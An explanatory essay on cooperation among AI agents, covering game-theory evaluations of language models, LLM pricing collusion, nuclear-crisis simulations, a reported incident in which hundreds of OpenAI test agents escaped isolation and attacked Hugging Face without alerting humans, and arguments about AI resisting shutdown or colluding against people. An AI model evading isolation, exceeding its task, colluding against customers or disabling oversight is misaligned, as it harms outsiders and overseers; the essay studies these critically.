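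In the original single-round games, the five newer entries defected almost every time. One was Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched off, so defection did not depend on reasoning before answering. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about 20% of the time.

The next table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates. The figures for individual games are calculated from the average payoffs in CoopEval.

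| Rules | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single round, no mechanism** | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| **Repetition with the same partners** | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| **Reputation, partners' own records** | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| **Reputation, fuller records** | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| **Mediator** | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
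| **Contract** | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

In theory all these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, so the differences come from how well the models used them. Contracts and mediators worked best. The models proposed their own contracts and mediators and voted on which to adopt, and one good proposal was often enough. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the other players did, so a model under such a contract could choose well without trust or foresight.

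Mediators were a little harder for the models to use. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate their choice to the mediator even when delegating could not hurt them. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one move was always best, then chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable".

Contracts could also leave some players worse off. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had free-ridden. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each player gets from full cooperation. Claude's average varied widely between repetitions, so the exact figure means little. But Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" when it had a contract.

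Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed. Under the reputation rules, models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one with no record. Models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected.

Fuller records made the results worse, although in theory the extra information should help. The models also cooperated more under reputation when the game was *less* likely to continue. Under plain repetition, changing the continuation probability between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference, which is easier to defend because all those values are above the prisoner's dilemma threshold of one half.

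Tewolde and colleagues then simulated selection for payoff. They began with equal numbers of each model and repeatedly increased the share of the models that earned more than average. Without a mechanism, selection drove out the more cooperative GPT-4o, and the average gain fell from 7% to 2%. With mechanisms, selection had the opposite effect.

| Rules | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
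| **No mechanism** | 7% | 2% |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% |

The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation, because players in that setting had no fixed partners. Where they could run it, models that cooperated reliably did well with each other and replaced those that did not.

The result is encouraging for anyone designing markets for AI agents, but selection only changed the proportions of six existing entries. It did not train any of them to find new ways of exploiting the rules. Every run also began with the same proportions, and a population that started with more defectors might have produced a different result.

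### Disposition, correct play or prompt

A model might defect because training gave it a selfish disposition, because it worked out the best way to score points, or because it is reacting to the wording of the prompt. The evidence for a fixed disposition is weak.

CoopEval told each model to maximise its own points, and in a single prisoner's dilemma the way to do that is to defect. Models that defected were therefore following instructions, and the experiment can't show how they would behave if a user asked them to be fair or gave them no goal.

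The other two papers are more informative about this, because neither Li and Shirado nor Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the models a goal. Most of the reasoning models still cooperated less. They may treat any game with points as a request for the highest score. Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning techniques carry a competitive bias from programs built to win at poker, but they don't test this. It also fits poorly with the results of the dictator game, where reasoning models gave away a substantial share of their points for nothing in return.

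Tewolde and colleagues have a different guess about why the newer models defected with or without a reasoning stage. Developers now commonly train models on reasoning written by earlier models, even when the new models are meant to answer immediately. CoopEval does not test this explanation either.

The same model can also look cooperative in one experiment and selfish in another. GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas but in only about half of CoopEval's. The payoffs were in the same proportions, but CoopEval told the model to maximise its own points and to reason before choosing. DeepSeek-V3 contributed in 23% of Li and Shirado's public goods games, yet it never free-rode in the repeated game with rewards and punishments. If these models have a disposition, it doesn't predict much about what they will do under new rules.

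Some apparently correct play may come from memory. The models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is partly because the game appears so often in the models' training text. Neutral labels hide the game's name but not its payoffs, so a model could still recognise the game from them and repeat the textbook answer, which is to defect.

The models also did not always play well. Tewolde and colleagues included the stag hunt as a check, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o regularly failed to choose the better outcome. Even the lower-scoring students at Warwick had managed to choose it, though they had many rounds to learn.

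These experiments count against the general claim that more intelligent agents cooperate more. When nothing rewarded cooperation, newer and more capable models cooperated less than GPT-4o. The results fit the conditional claim better, because the same models cooperated once contracts or mediators made it worthwhile. When the models explained their choices under these mechanisms, they most often cited their own payoff and how they expected the others to play.

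But the researchers had instructed the models to care about nothing else. The results show that capable models with selfish goals can reach cooperative outcomes under suitable rules, but not what goals a model will have when nobody assigns it one. All the models in CoopEval also date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones, which might make better use of reputations.

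### How people treat AI partners

People tend to cooperate less with machines than with each other, which researchers call the machine penalty. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could remove this penalty, with 1,152 students in three Chinese cities.

Each student played ten prisoner's dilemmas for money, with a new partner each time. Before choosing, partners exchanged four messages. Some students played with other students, and the rest with agents running on GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. Wang and colleagues told these agents to adopt a cooperative, selfish or fair persona. The fair agents were meant to balance their own interest against the common interest, with a slight preference for their own. In the main version, the students knew whether they were playing with people or machines.

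Students cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other students. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agents and about one standard deviation less with the selfish agents. The main results were the same in a second version, where students knew only that their partners might be people or machines.

The students rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy and likeable than human partners, and the agents did almost always cooperate and keep their promises. But this reliability also made them safe to exploit. When Wang and colleagues asked students to guess how often others in their group had cooperated, those who played with cooperative agents were split. Some expected the others to return the agents' generosity, and some expected them to take advantage of it. Students who played with fair agents expected everyone else to cooperate often.

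Fair agents sometimes agreed to cooperate and then defected. People who read the agents' reasoning found that most of these defections were meant to avoid risk or an unequal result. Wang and colleagues think students responded well because the agents behaved like many people, cooperating willingly but withdrawing if they expected the other side to cheat.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the fair persona also affected what the agents wrote. Fair agents reached agreements with students more often than any other kind of partner did, and students found their messages clearer and more courteous than other students' messages. It would be rash to conclude that an AI system should break promises now and then to win people's cooperation. A better test would hold the messages fixed and vary only how the agent responds to cheating.

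All three types of agent used the same model and the same instructions about how to reason, and differed only in the persona that the prompt described. Some nearly always cooperated and others usually defected, so changing the persona was enough to change an agent's disposition to cooperate.

### Models in simulated crises

To study behaviour closer to war, researchers have asked language models to advise governments, or to act for them, in invented crises.

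*The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, describes two studies of language models by the institute's researchers. The earlier study, done with the company Scale AI, collected 66,473 data points on how models choose between options in foreign policy crises. Qwen2, a Chinese model, chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time. Two American models, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were about as escalatory, followed by the Chinese model DeepSeek.

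These results give little support for presenting escalation mainly as a problem with Chinese models, as the article does. Qwen2, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro all date from 2024, so their rates are a poor guide to the systems that governments might use now.

The follow-up study tested seven American and Chinese models on questions about nuclear weapons. DeepSeek recommended using them in more than 10% of its choices in crisis scenarios. DeepSeek and Qwen each chose to threaten nuclear use about 20% of the time, more often than any other model, and were also the most likely to recommend that states acquire nuclear weapons. The contrast between Chinese and American models is clearer here. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also tests frontier models on nuclear escalation, proliferation and arms control.

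The 10% rate can't be read as the chance that a real crisis would turn nuclear. If governments had used nuclear weapons in a tenth of the crises as serious as those in the study, and the crises were independent, the chance of getting through 30 of them without nuclear use would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Yet no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Either DeepSeek chose nuclear use much more readily than governments have, or the invented crises were more extreme than most real ones. Figures for human officials facing the same choices would help to tell these explanations apart, but CSIS gives none.

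The scenarios themselves can push a model towards escalation. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put frontier models through simulated nuclear crises. In one scenario, the model is told that its opponent wants to overthrow the model's government, not to gain territory. Defeat will mean prison or death for the country's leaders, and waiting gives the opponent more time to organise a coup. The model is also told that there is a taboo against nuclear weapons, but that, faced with national annihilation, "all options must be considered".

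According to Fearon's theory, this scenario lacks much of what normally makes a settlement possible. Control of a government is harder to divide than territory. The opponent also grows stronger with time, which gives the model a motive for preventive war. The scenario lasts at most 20 turns, and a known final turn weakens any threat of later retaliation. A model that escalates here may be reasoning correctly about a situation in which peace is hard to reach, so its choice would be weak evidence of how it would handle a dispute over trade or an island.

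A model in a simulation also faces no real consequences for being wrong. If its instructions mention only victory and survival, it may give the destruction of a simulated city almost no weight. Real leaders have secret intelligence, advisers who disagree with them and time to check whether a warning is false. In 2024 the United States and China both said that humans would keep authority over decisions to launch nuclear weapons, so a person would have to accept a model's recommendation before it had any effect.

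A model used as an adviser could still do harm, because CSIS warns that it can affect which options officials consider reasonable. Simulations are most useful for studying that risk when researchers change one feature of a crisis at a time. CSIS reports that some models were more likely to recommend escalation for the United States, Britain and France than for Russia or China. If this happens when only the country changes, officials in Washington and Beijing could get different advice from the same system about the same dispute.

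## Cooperation among algorithms and AI agents in use

In real markets and computer networks, cooperation often harms outsiders, which it doesn't do in most of the games described so far. Sellers who cooperate to keep prices up make their customers pay more, and in July 2026 several hundred AI agents worked together to break into a company's systems.

### Why sellers gain by keeping prices up

Competing sellers face a social dilemma. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) illustrates it with a simulated market in which four sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. When all four charge the competitive price, no seller would gain by changing its price alone, but together they would earn the most at the monopoly price.

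| | Competitive price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| **Price** | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| **Profit per seller, each round** | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| **Customers who buy nothing** | 2% | 24% |

If three sellers charge the monopoly price and the fourth cuts its price to 1.50, the fourth earns 0.34 for that round and the others earn 0.08 each. If everyone then returns permanently to the competitive price, as under grim trigger, a seller gains nothing by cutting its price when the continuation probability is at least (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54. Far-sighted sellers can therefore cooperate to keep prices high, while their customers pay about 50% more or don't buy.

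Competition authorities can prosecute managers who agree on prices. But the law generally requires an agreement, and pricing programs may reach the same result without one.

### Programs that learn to charge more

This is usually called *algorithmic collusion*. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the idea to about 2015. It became a major topic after a simulation by Calvano and colleagues (2020), which Lee describes. Two simulated sellers used Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions, keeps a running estimate of the long-term profit from each, and increasingly chooses the one with the highest estimate. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

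Both programs ended up charging more than the competitive price. They had also learned to punish a price cut by cutting their own prices, and then return to the high price. A program that tries a cut against such a rival gains briefly but then earns less for several rounds, so its estimate of the value of cutting falls.

Other researchers cited by Lee have shown that programs can also appear to collude because they stopped experimenting before finding that undercutting was profitable. Customers lose either way, but a program that has merely missed a more profitable price is not cooperating. The punishments in Calvano and colleagues' simulation suggest that its programs did more than miss a better price, though researchers still disagree about how to interpret such results.

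German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Assad and colleagues (2024), as Lee reports, studied how margins changed when stations adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted it, but not after only one had. This suggests that the software weakened competition, since a single adopter should also have gained if the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better. The pattern does not show how the software weakened competition. Stations also chose when to adopt it, so other local changes could have contributed to the rise in margins.

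*Institutional AI* (2026) reports that automatic repricing is also widespread on Amazon Marketplace. It describes another form of collusion, in which online platforms and sellers separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of AI agents that shop on customers' behalf.

### Language models that set prices

Fish and colleagues (2024) put agents running on GPT-4 in the same kind of market and told them to maximise long-run profit. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that they claimed the first experiment in which language models colluded on prices without being told to. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, and in their written plans they expressed concern about price wars. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how high prices went.

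Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether foresight affected collusion, using agents that ran on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents told to maximise long-term profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. Two told to consider only the short term charged roughly the competitive price. Both pairs used the same model, so the difference came from the goal in the prompt, and its direction matched the theory of repeated games. Adding more sellers eventually made collusion harder. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three long-term sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five.

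Lee tested the cheapest model from each of four developers, with as little reasoning as the settings allowed. Each market had four copies of the same model. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 79%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72% and DeepSeek's model 24%.

Copies of GPT-5 nano charged the most, an average of 2.62, well above even the monopoly price. But they lost so many customers that they earned less than they would have under competition, so high prices alone are poor evidence that sellers are cooperating.

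Even in the profitable markets, the agents may have used little strategy. After the first 30 rounds, the Claude and Gemini agents rarely changed their prices, and when a rival newly undercut them, they cut their own prices only about one time in five. A rival could therefore have undercut them with little risk. Their high prices may have come more from a habit of leaving prices alone than from any threat of retaliation.

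Firms have begun to let language models set real prices. Keppo and colleagues cite Delta Airlines, which uses generative AI for some of its domestic fares, and Anthropic, which let Claude set prices in a small shop. They think the practice is too recent to have produced large-scale public data, so the evidence that language models collude still comes from simulations.

It is also unclear whether telling the agents not to collude would be enough. Keppo and colleagues found that such instructions affected GPT-5-mini. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Lee summarises, found that prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

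### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It gave tens of thousands of agents each a task from the ExploitGym benchmark. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that the agents obtained some of Hugging Face's internal data and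 copied four private collections of code.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. To pass, they had to retrieve a secret code by exploiting one particular flaw, which could not be used that way. They worked out the codes by other means but believed that an automated scorer would check their method and fail them.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. It had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

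The agents had misunderstood the test. OpenAI's scorer did not check their method, so they could have passed with the codes they already had, and the attack they cooperated on could not have improved their scores.

#### How the agents worked together

The agents divided up the work, shared tools and developed conventions for pausing or vetoing one another's actions. One agent organised hundreds of others and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments. METR believes the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. In CooperBench, by contrast, agents did worse together than alone.

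Coordination often failed, though. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports one agent's complaint that others had ignored its requests to pause.

Some agents cooperated in the strict sense, helping others to their own disadvantage. They volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances, so that others could learn from the results. METR saw few explicit trades and did not notice agents free-riding on the work of others. Reciprocity explains little of the volunteering, because an agent whose run had ended could not receive a favour in return.

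The sacrifices were often smaller than they look. Many volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the code for their task. One agent that still had plenty of computing budget hesitated, gave in to pressure from the others, and reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another abandoned an experiment because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

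#### Which agents did not take part

Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the message board, but this does not mean that they refused to cooperate. The agents that used it were mostly stuck on their tasks. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved.

A better comparison is with the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them joined in. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out entirely. There may have been others, because METR checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for agents that recognised they were doing something unintended.

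More often, agents had doubts but carried on. One noted that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another blocked a plan to email a dataset's owner for access because it considered this manipulative, but METR thinks the same agent probably took part in the attack.

No agent alerted a human. In a search of all its transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that had even considered it.

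The transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to do most of the reading. METR warns that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The evidence is stronger for the scale of the messaging and the attack than for the agents' reasons.

#### Why they may have cooperated so readily

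About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single internal OpenAI research model, and the rest ran on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They all faced the same supposed obstacle, so a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. Much of their cooperation did not require overcoming a conflict of interest, which makes it closer to what Keohane calls harmony.

Their training probably contributed too. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and it believes the unauthorised messaging began when models carried this behaviour over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. Agents had first left each other messages during training in May, and OpenAI trained the main model while that channel was open. The incident is therefore weak evidence that intelligence alone leads agents to cooperate, but stronger evidence that agents with similar training and aims can cooperate on a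 large scale even when their developer has tried to prevent it.

The behaviour may not be limited to OpenAI's models, since METR mentions reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents. But the behaviour of agents from one developer, working on similar tasks, is weak evidence of how agents from rival developers would treat each other.

### Agents with different makers and goals

The pricing experiments provide some evidence on mixed groups. Keppo and colleagues varied one difference between two sellers at a time.

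| The two sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| **Same model, both with long-term goals** | 22% |
| **Larger and smaller model, both with long-term goals** | 21% |
| **One long-term goal, one short-term goal** | 10% |
| **One with less data about past prices** | 7% |
| **Language model and Q-learning program** | 2% to 8% |

A difference in size hardly affected collusion, but the other differences weakened it considerably. The agent with the short-term goal had little reason to punish a price cut, which gave its partner less reason to keep prices high. The Q-learning program apparently could not interpret the language model's attempts to establish a high price.

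Lee's experiment tested whether mixing models from different companies affected collusion. On average, markets with more than one model reached 31% of the possible gain from collusion, compared with 40% for markets with one model, a difference that could be due to chance. A market with two copies of Gemini and two of Claude reached 92%, more than either model reached when all the copies were its own.

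A market with one model from each of the four developers reached only 2%. This drop is not statistically significant after Lee corrects for testing seven mixtures (the *p*-value rises from 0.017 to 0.117). Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

Having different makers does not seem to prevent agents from cooperating. Different goals may be a bigger obstacle. Lee's agents were all told to maximise long-run profit, whereas collusion weakened when Keppo and colleagues gave two copies of one model different time horizons. This comparison is only suggestive, because neither study varied both makers and goals. When agents can choose their partners, their choices also matter. Lee cites an experiment by Papachristou and Yuan (2025) in which language models forming networks preferred links to models like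 themselves.

Agents can also compete with the partners they cooperate with. In Lee's mixed markets, the sellers jointly overcharged customers while competing over the proceeds. Gemini did the most to keep prices high, but other sellers charged slightly less and took more customers. DeepSeek's model earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT.

Asking only whether AI agents cooperate therefore leaves out whom they cooperate with and against. In a test that recorded only how agents treat one another, a pricing agent that never undercuts its rivals would look highly cooperative, and so would the agents that gave up their own tasks to help others attack Hugging Face. A more informative test would include a customer or another outsider who loses when the agents cooperate, and would measure how much they are willing to harm that outsider.

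## Arguments from cooperation to AI friendliness or hostility

People who expect friendly AI and people who expect hostile AI can agree that intelligent agents are good at finding deals. They disagree about what an advanced AI would want, what humans could offer it, and whether either side could trust the other to keep an agreement.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Pinker thinks that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he describes intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and adds that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He argues that humans often want power because they evolved by natural selection, a competitive process, whereas AI systems are designed by engineers and need not have the same drive. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly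 argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate "any more than horns do".

This removes one reason to expect AI hostility, but it gives no reason to expect friendliness, because intelligence may no more bring a wish to protect people than a wish to dominate them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis states the general principle that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Chess programs make this plausible. If a programmer reverses the way a program scores positions, the same search will select moves for losing as skilfully as it did for winning.

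Pinker and Bostrom therefore both assume that an agent's intelligence does not determine its goals, although Pinker is much less worried about AI. Some philosophers reject this assumption because they think that moral truths exist and that any sufficiently rational agent would act on them. Bostrom answers that an agent could be superb at prediction and planning without caring about morality. But his thesis only describes which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Developers train language models on human writing and reward them for being helpful, so the goals of real systems may be much closer to human goals than randomly chosen goals would be.

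The argument that independent goals lead to hostility comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. He argued that almost any goal gives an agent reason to stay switched on, prevent changes to its goals, gain resources and improve its abilities. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals converge on the same useful subgoals.

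Suppose an AI values finishing a task at 100 and has a 90% chance of finishing if it keeps running. It expects a 10% chance that people will switch it off first, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81. Even with no fear of death or wish to rule, it could raise this to 90 by disabling the off switch. But if people would notice the attempt with probability *q* and then certainly shut it down, disabling the switch is worth 90 × (1 − *q*), so the AI does better to leave the switch alone whenever *q* is above 10%.

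Omohundro's argument thus shows that an AI could have a reason to resist people, but not that this reason would outweigh its other reasons. LeCun also objected, in a 2019 public exchange with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a robot that fetches coffee needs to stay on only until it has delivered the coffee, and that its designers can build safeguards into its goals. This is a good reply for limited tasks, but it is weaker for an open-ended goal, such as increasing a company's profits, because the AI always has more to gain by staying on.

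An AI also doesn't need an ambitious goal to do harm. METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how a test was scored.

### Comparative advantage and the weaker party's land

Another hopeful argument is that even a selfish AI would gain from trading with people. By Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, as long as they give up different amounts of one good to make another. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI, so they can specialise and trade with it.

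*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives a simple example of trade between a person and an AI. The person uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. The AI uses only 5 joules to make a hamburger and 20 to make a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, she gets two hamburgers for the energy it would have taken her to make one. The AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers and gets a video that it would have used 20 joules to make.

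Now suppose the person's energy comes from a plot of land that yields 10,000 joules a day. The AI saves 10 joules a day by trading with her, but if it takes the land, it gets all 10,000, enough to make 500 videos or 2,000 hamburgers.

| | Person gets each day | AI gains each day |
|---|---|---|
| **They trade, and she keeps the land** | 2 hamburgers | 10 joules |
| **The AI takes the land** | nothing | 10,000 joules, minus the cost of taking it |
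| **She leases the land for 1,000 hamburgers** | 1,000 hamburgers | 5,000 joules |

The person always has a comparative advantage in making videos, because she gives up one hamburger per video while the AI gives up four. But the AI still gains by taking her land unless doing so would use more than 9,990 joules a day.

The third row shows that secure ownership would protect her far better than her labour does, and would even make her rich. A tenant would be much worse off, though, even if everyone obeyed the law. Her video is worth at most four hamburgers to the AI, so she can't pay more than that in rent, while the AI could pay up to 2,000.

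Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this kind of objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Ricardo's law did not save horses from slaughter when cars replaced them, or Native Americans from losing their land. "Their labor wasn’t necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on," he writes. If the sun's output were a fortune of $170 billion, the sunlight that reaches Earth would be worth about $77. He argues that a superintelligence would leave even this sunlight to humans only if they could use it to produce more of what the superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could.

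In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly argue that a superintelligence would have better uses for the resources that keep people alive. Trade would protect people only if they were worth more to the AI alive and free than displaced.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that a party strong enough to force others to work, or to take what they own, doesn't have to pay them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that comparative advantage shows who should do which task, not how much anyone will earn, so people could always have work and still not earn enough to eat.

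Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, defend a more careful version of the hopeful argument. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and is better than people at every task. If it is short of computer chips, it may hire people to maintain its servers so that it can use every chip to look for primes. In return, it can give them things it can easily provide, such as vaccine formulas. But if it is short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

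The hopeful case therefore requires the AI's scarcest resource to be one that people don't use. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more capable AI might meet this condition, because if it were short of energy, it could build fusion reactors and then be limited by chips instead. That is possible, but human workers would also have to be hard to replace. If simple robots that need few chips could maintain the servers, the AI would have little reason to hire people even with unlimited energy.

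### Why people don't trade with ants

*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that humans don't trade with ants mainly because we can't talk to them. It responds to a common argument that AI wouldn't trade with humans, just as humans don't trade with ants, because ants have nothing we want that we couldn't just take. Grace calls this explanation "broadly wrong". Ants could do useful jobs, such as cleaning places that people can't reach, and would accept payment in food. An AI could talk to humans, so the main obstacle to trading with ants wouldn't apply.

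Grace's argument shows that a large gap in intelligence doesn't by itself rule out trade. But what the weaker side gets still depends on what it can offer or withhold. An ant colony that could talk might arrange to leave a building site, which would save the builders the trouble of destroying it, but they would give it much in return only if it could delay them or do something they valued. And although people can't turn ants into better workers, an advanced AI might be able to replace people with machines.

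### Law and property as shared habits

Some optimists hope that law, rather than the value of human labour, will protect people, because secure ownership does so much for the weaker party. In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should care more about sharing a legal system with robots than about sharing values with them. He compared living among highly capable robots to retiring in a foreign country, where a retiree with no skills to sell can still live well if the locals respect property. If robots use the same law to keep peace among themselves, they may leave human property alone too.

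Powerful groups do sometimes respect the property of people who can't vote. Salib and Goldstein note that American courts enforce the contracts of non-citizens and foreign companies, and that governments seldom tax these groups so heavily that their rights become worthless. Such taxes would destroy the gains from dealing with them.

They also give the Portuguese Inquisition as an example of a state ignoring this. It seized the assets of wealthy merchants, many of them from families that had converted from Judaism. Foreign merchants who had lent money to the victims couldn't get it back, so they became reluctant to do business in Portugal. The damage to the country's trade supports Hanson's view that property rules are worth keeping. But the Inquisition carried on because it kept the proceeds while others bore much of the losses.

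Rules can also protect a group's members but not outsiders. European settlers respected one another's property while taking land from Native Americans. AI systems could keep contracts with each other while seizing human property, since they could easily tell which owners were human. Hanson's argument is strongest if AIs differ greatly in power, because a weaker AI might then fear that its property would be seized next.

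### When AIs cooperate with each other

Cooperation among AIs can be dangerous for the same reason that a cartel is bad for customers. Suppose humans and two AIs, A and B, each hold 30 units of resources. Any two can seize everything from the third, but the fight destroys 10 of the 90 units. If A and B join forces and split the remaining 80, they get 40 each and humans get nothing. If neither AI could trust the other, all three would be safe.

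Humans could try to break up the alliance by offering A 50 units to join them against B and keeping 30 for themselves. B could then offer A 60 and keep 20. Someone who is losing can always make a better offer, so the payoffs alone don't determine who will join whom. Much depends on whose promises the others believe. AIs that could inspect each other's code might have an advantage over humans, whose promises are harder to verify.

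*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes such an alliance. In one of its two endings, the United States and China each depend on a superintelligent AI that secretly has goals of its own. As the risk of war grows, the two AIs help to negotiate a peace. The governments believe that a new, jointly designed AI will enforce the treaty, but the old AIs have designed it to pursue a compromise between their own goals. The two countries do not go to war, but the new AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

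In the other ending, the American AI is loyal to the people who oversee it, but China's AI betrays its government in exchange for a share of distant space.

The scenario's logic is consistent with the theory of war, though the scenario is not evidence that any of this will happen. The AIs avoid a commitment problem by handing power to an agent built to carry out their deal. This works only if each AI can check that the other hasn't hidden anything in the new system, and neither expects to do better by exposing the plot. One of them might expose it if humans could credibly promise a large enough reward.

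AIs wouldn't need a government to act together. Goldstein describes how they might start by going on strike at companies that use AI workers, then pool money for research, and later fund their own police forces. Even poorly coordinated systems might be able to fight a guerrilla war.

He also cites an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a mob of twenty faces one man with six bullets. The mob can overpower him only if its members coordinate. Goldstein compares humanity to the man with the gun and AIs to the mob. He therefore suggests building AIs with a wide range of designs, so that they think differently and find it harder to unite.

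Copies of one system might not have the mob's problem, because a copy that cares only about a shared goal would be willing to take one of the bullets. Salib and Goldstein think that copies that have identical goals and can coordinate are best treated as a single decision-maker. The Hugging Face attack gives this view some support, since nearly all the agents involved were copies of one model. But the pricing experiments suggest that different goals might do more than different developers to prevent AIs from cooperating.

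### War between humans and AI

Fearon's reasoning implies that humans and AI, like rival states, would both gain by settling their disputes. But Goldstein argues that humans and AI would find it unusually hard to use three of the common ways of reaching peace.

The first difficulty is estimating who would win. Rival states can study each other's weapons and past wars, but humans and AI have never fought. A model's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of victory. Biological weapons wouldn't affect software, while AI might attack through computer networks and make decisions far faster than people can. Developers don't fully understand how their models work, so a model's behavior in a new situation may surprise them.

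Uncertainty alone needn't cause a war, because both sides could be unsure and still agree on the odds. But Goldstein thinks AIs and humans would often disagree, because they may analyse the same evidence differently and both have reason to bluff. Some leaders may also see no need to bargain with AI because they assume it could never be more than a docile tool.

Humans would have an advantage that rival states lack, because developers can run an AI thousands of times under controlled conditions and no government can do that with a foreign army. This advantage is smaller if the AI recognises the tests and hides its abilities.

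The second difficulty is that AI is growing stronger. Developers can make models more capable with more data and computing power, some abilities may appear suddenly, and AI may increasingly help to improve itself. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational rivals may be able to adjust their bargains if power shifts gradually. They have less chance to do so if it shifts suddenly.

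In this situation, humans have the motive for preventive war. A rising AI would usually prefer to wait, unless it expected humans to attack first. Switching the AI off would count as such an attack, so its developers might commit the first hostile act while believing they were doing routine maintenance.

Some compromises would change the balance of power. An AI would be stronger in the next negotiation if humans let it improve itself a little, and weaker if it accepted an off switch. Stalin's demand for Finnish islands posed the same problem, because giving them up would have weakened Finland in later negotiations.

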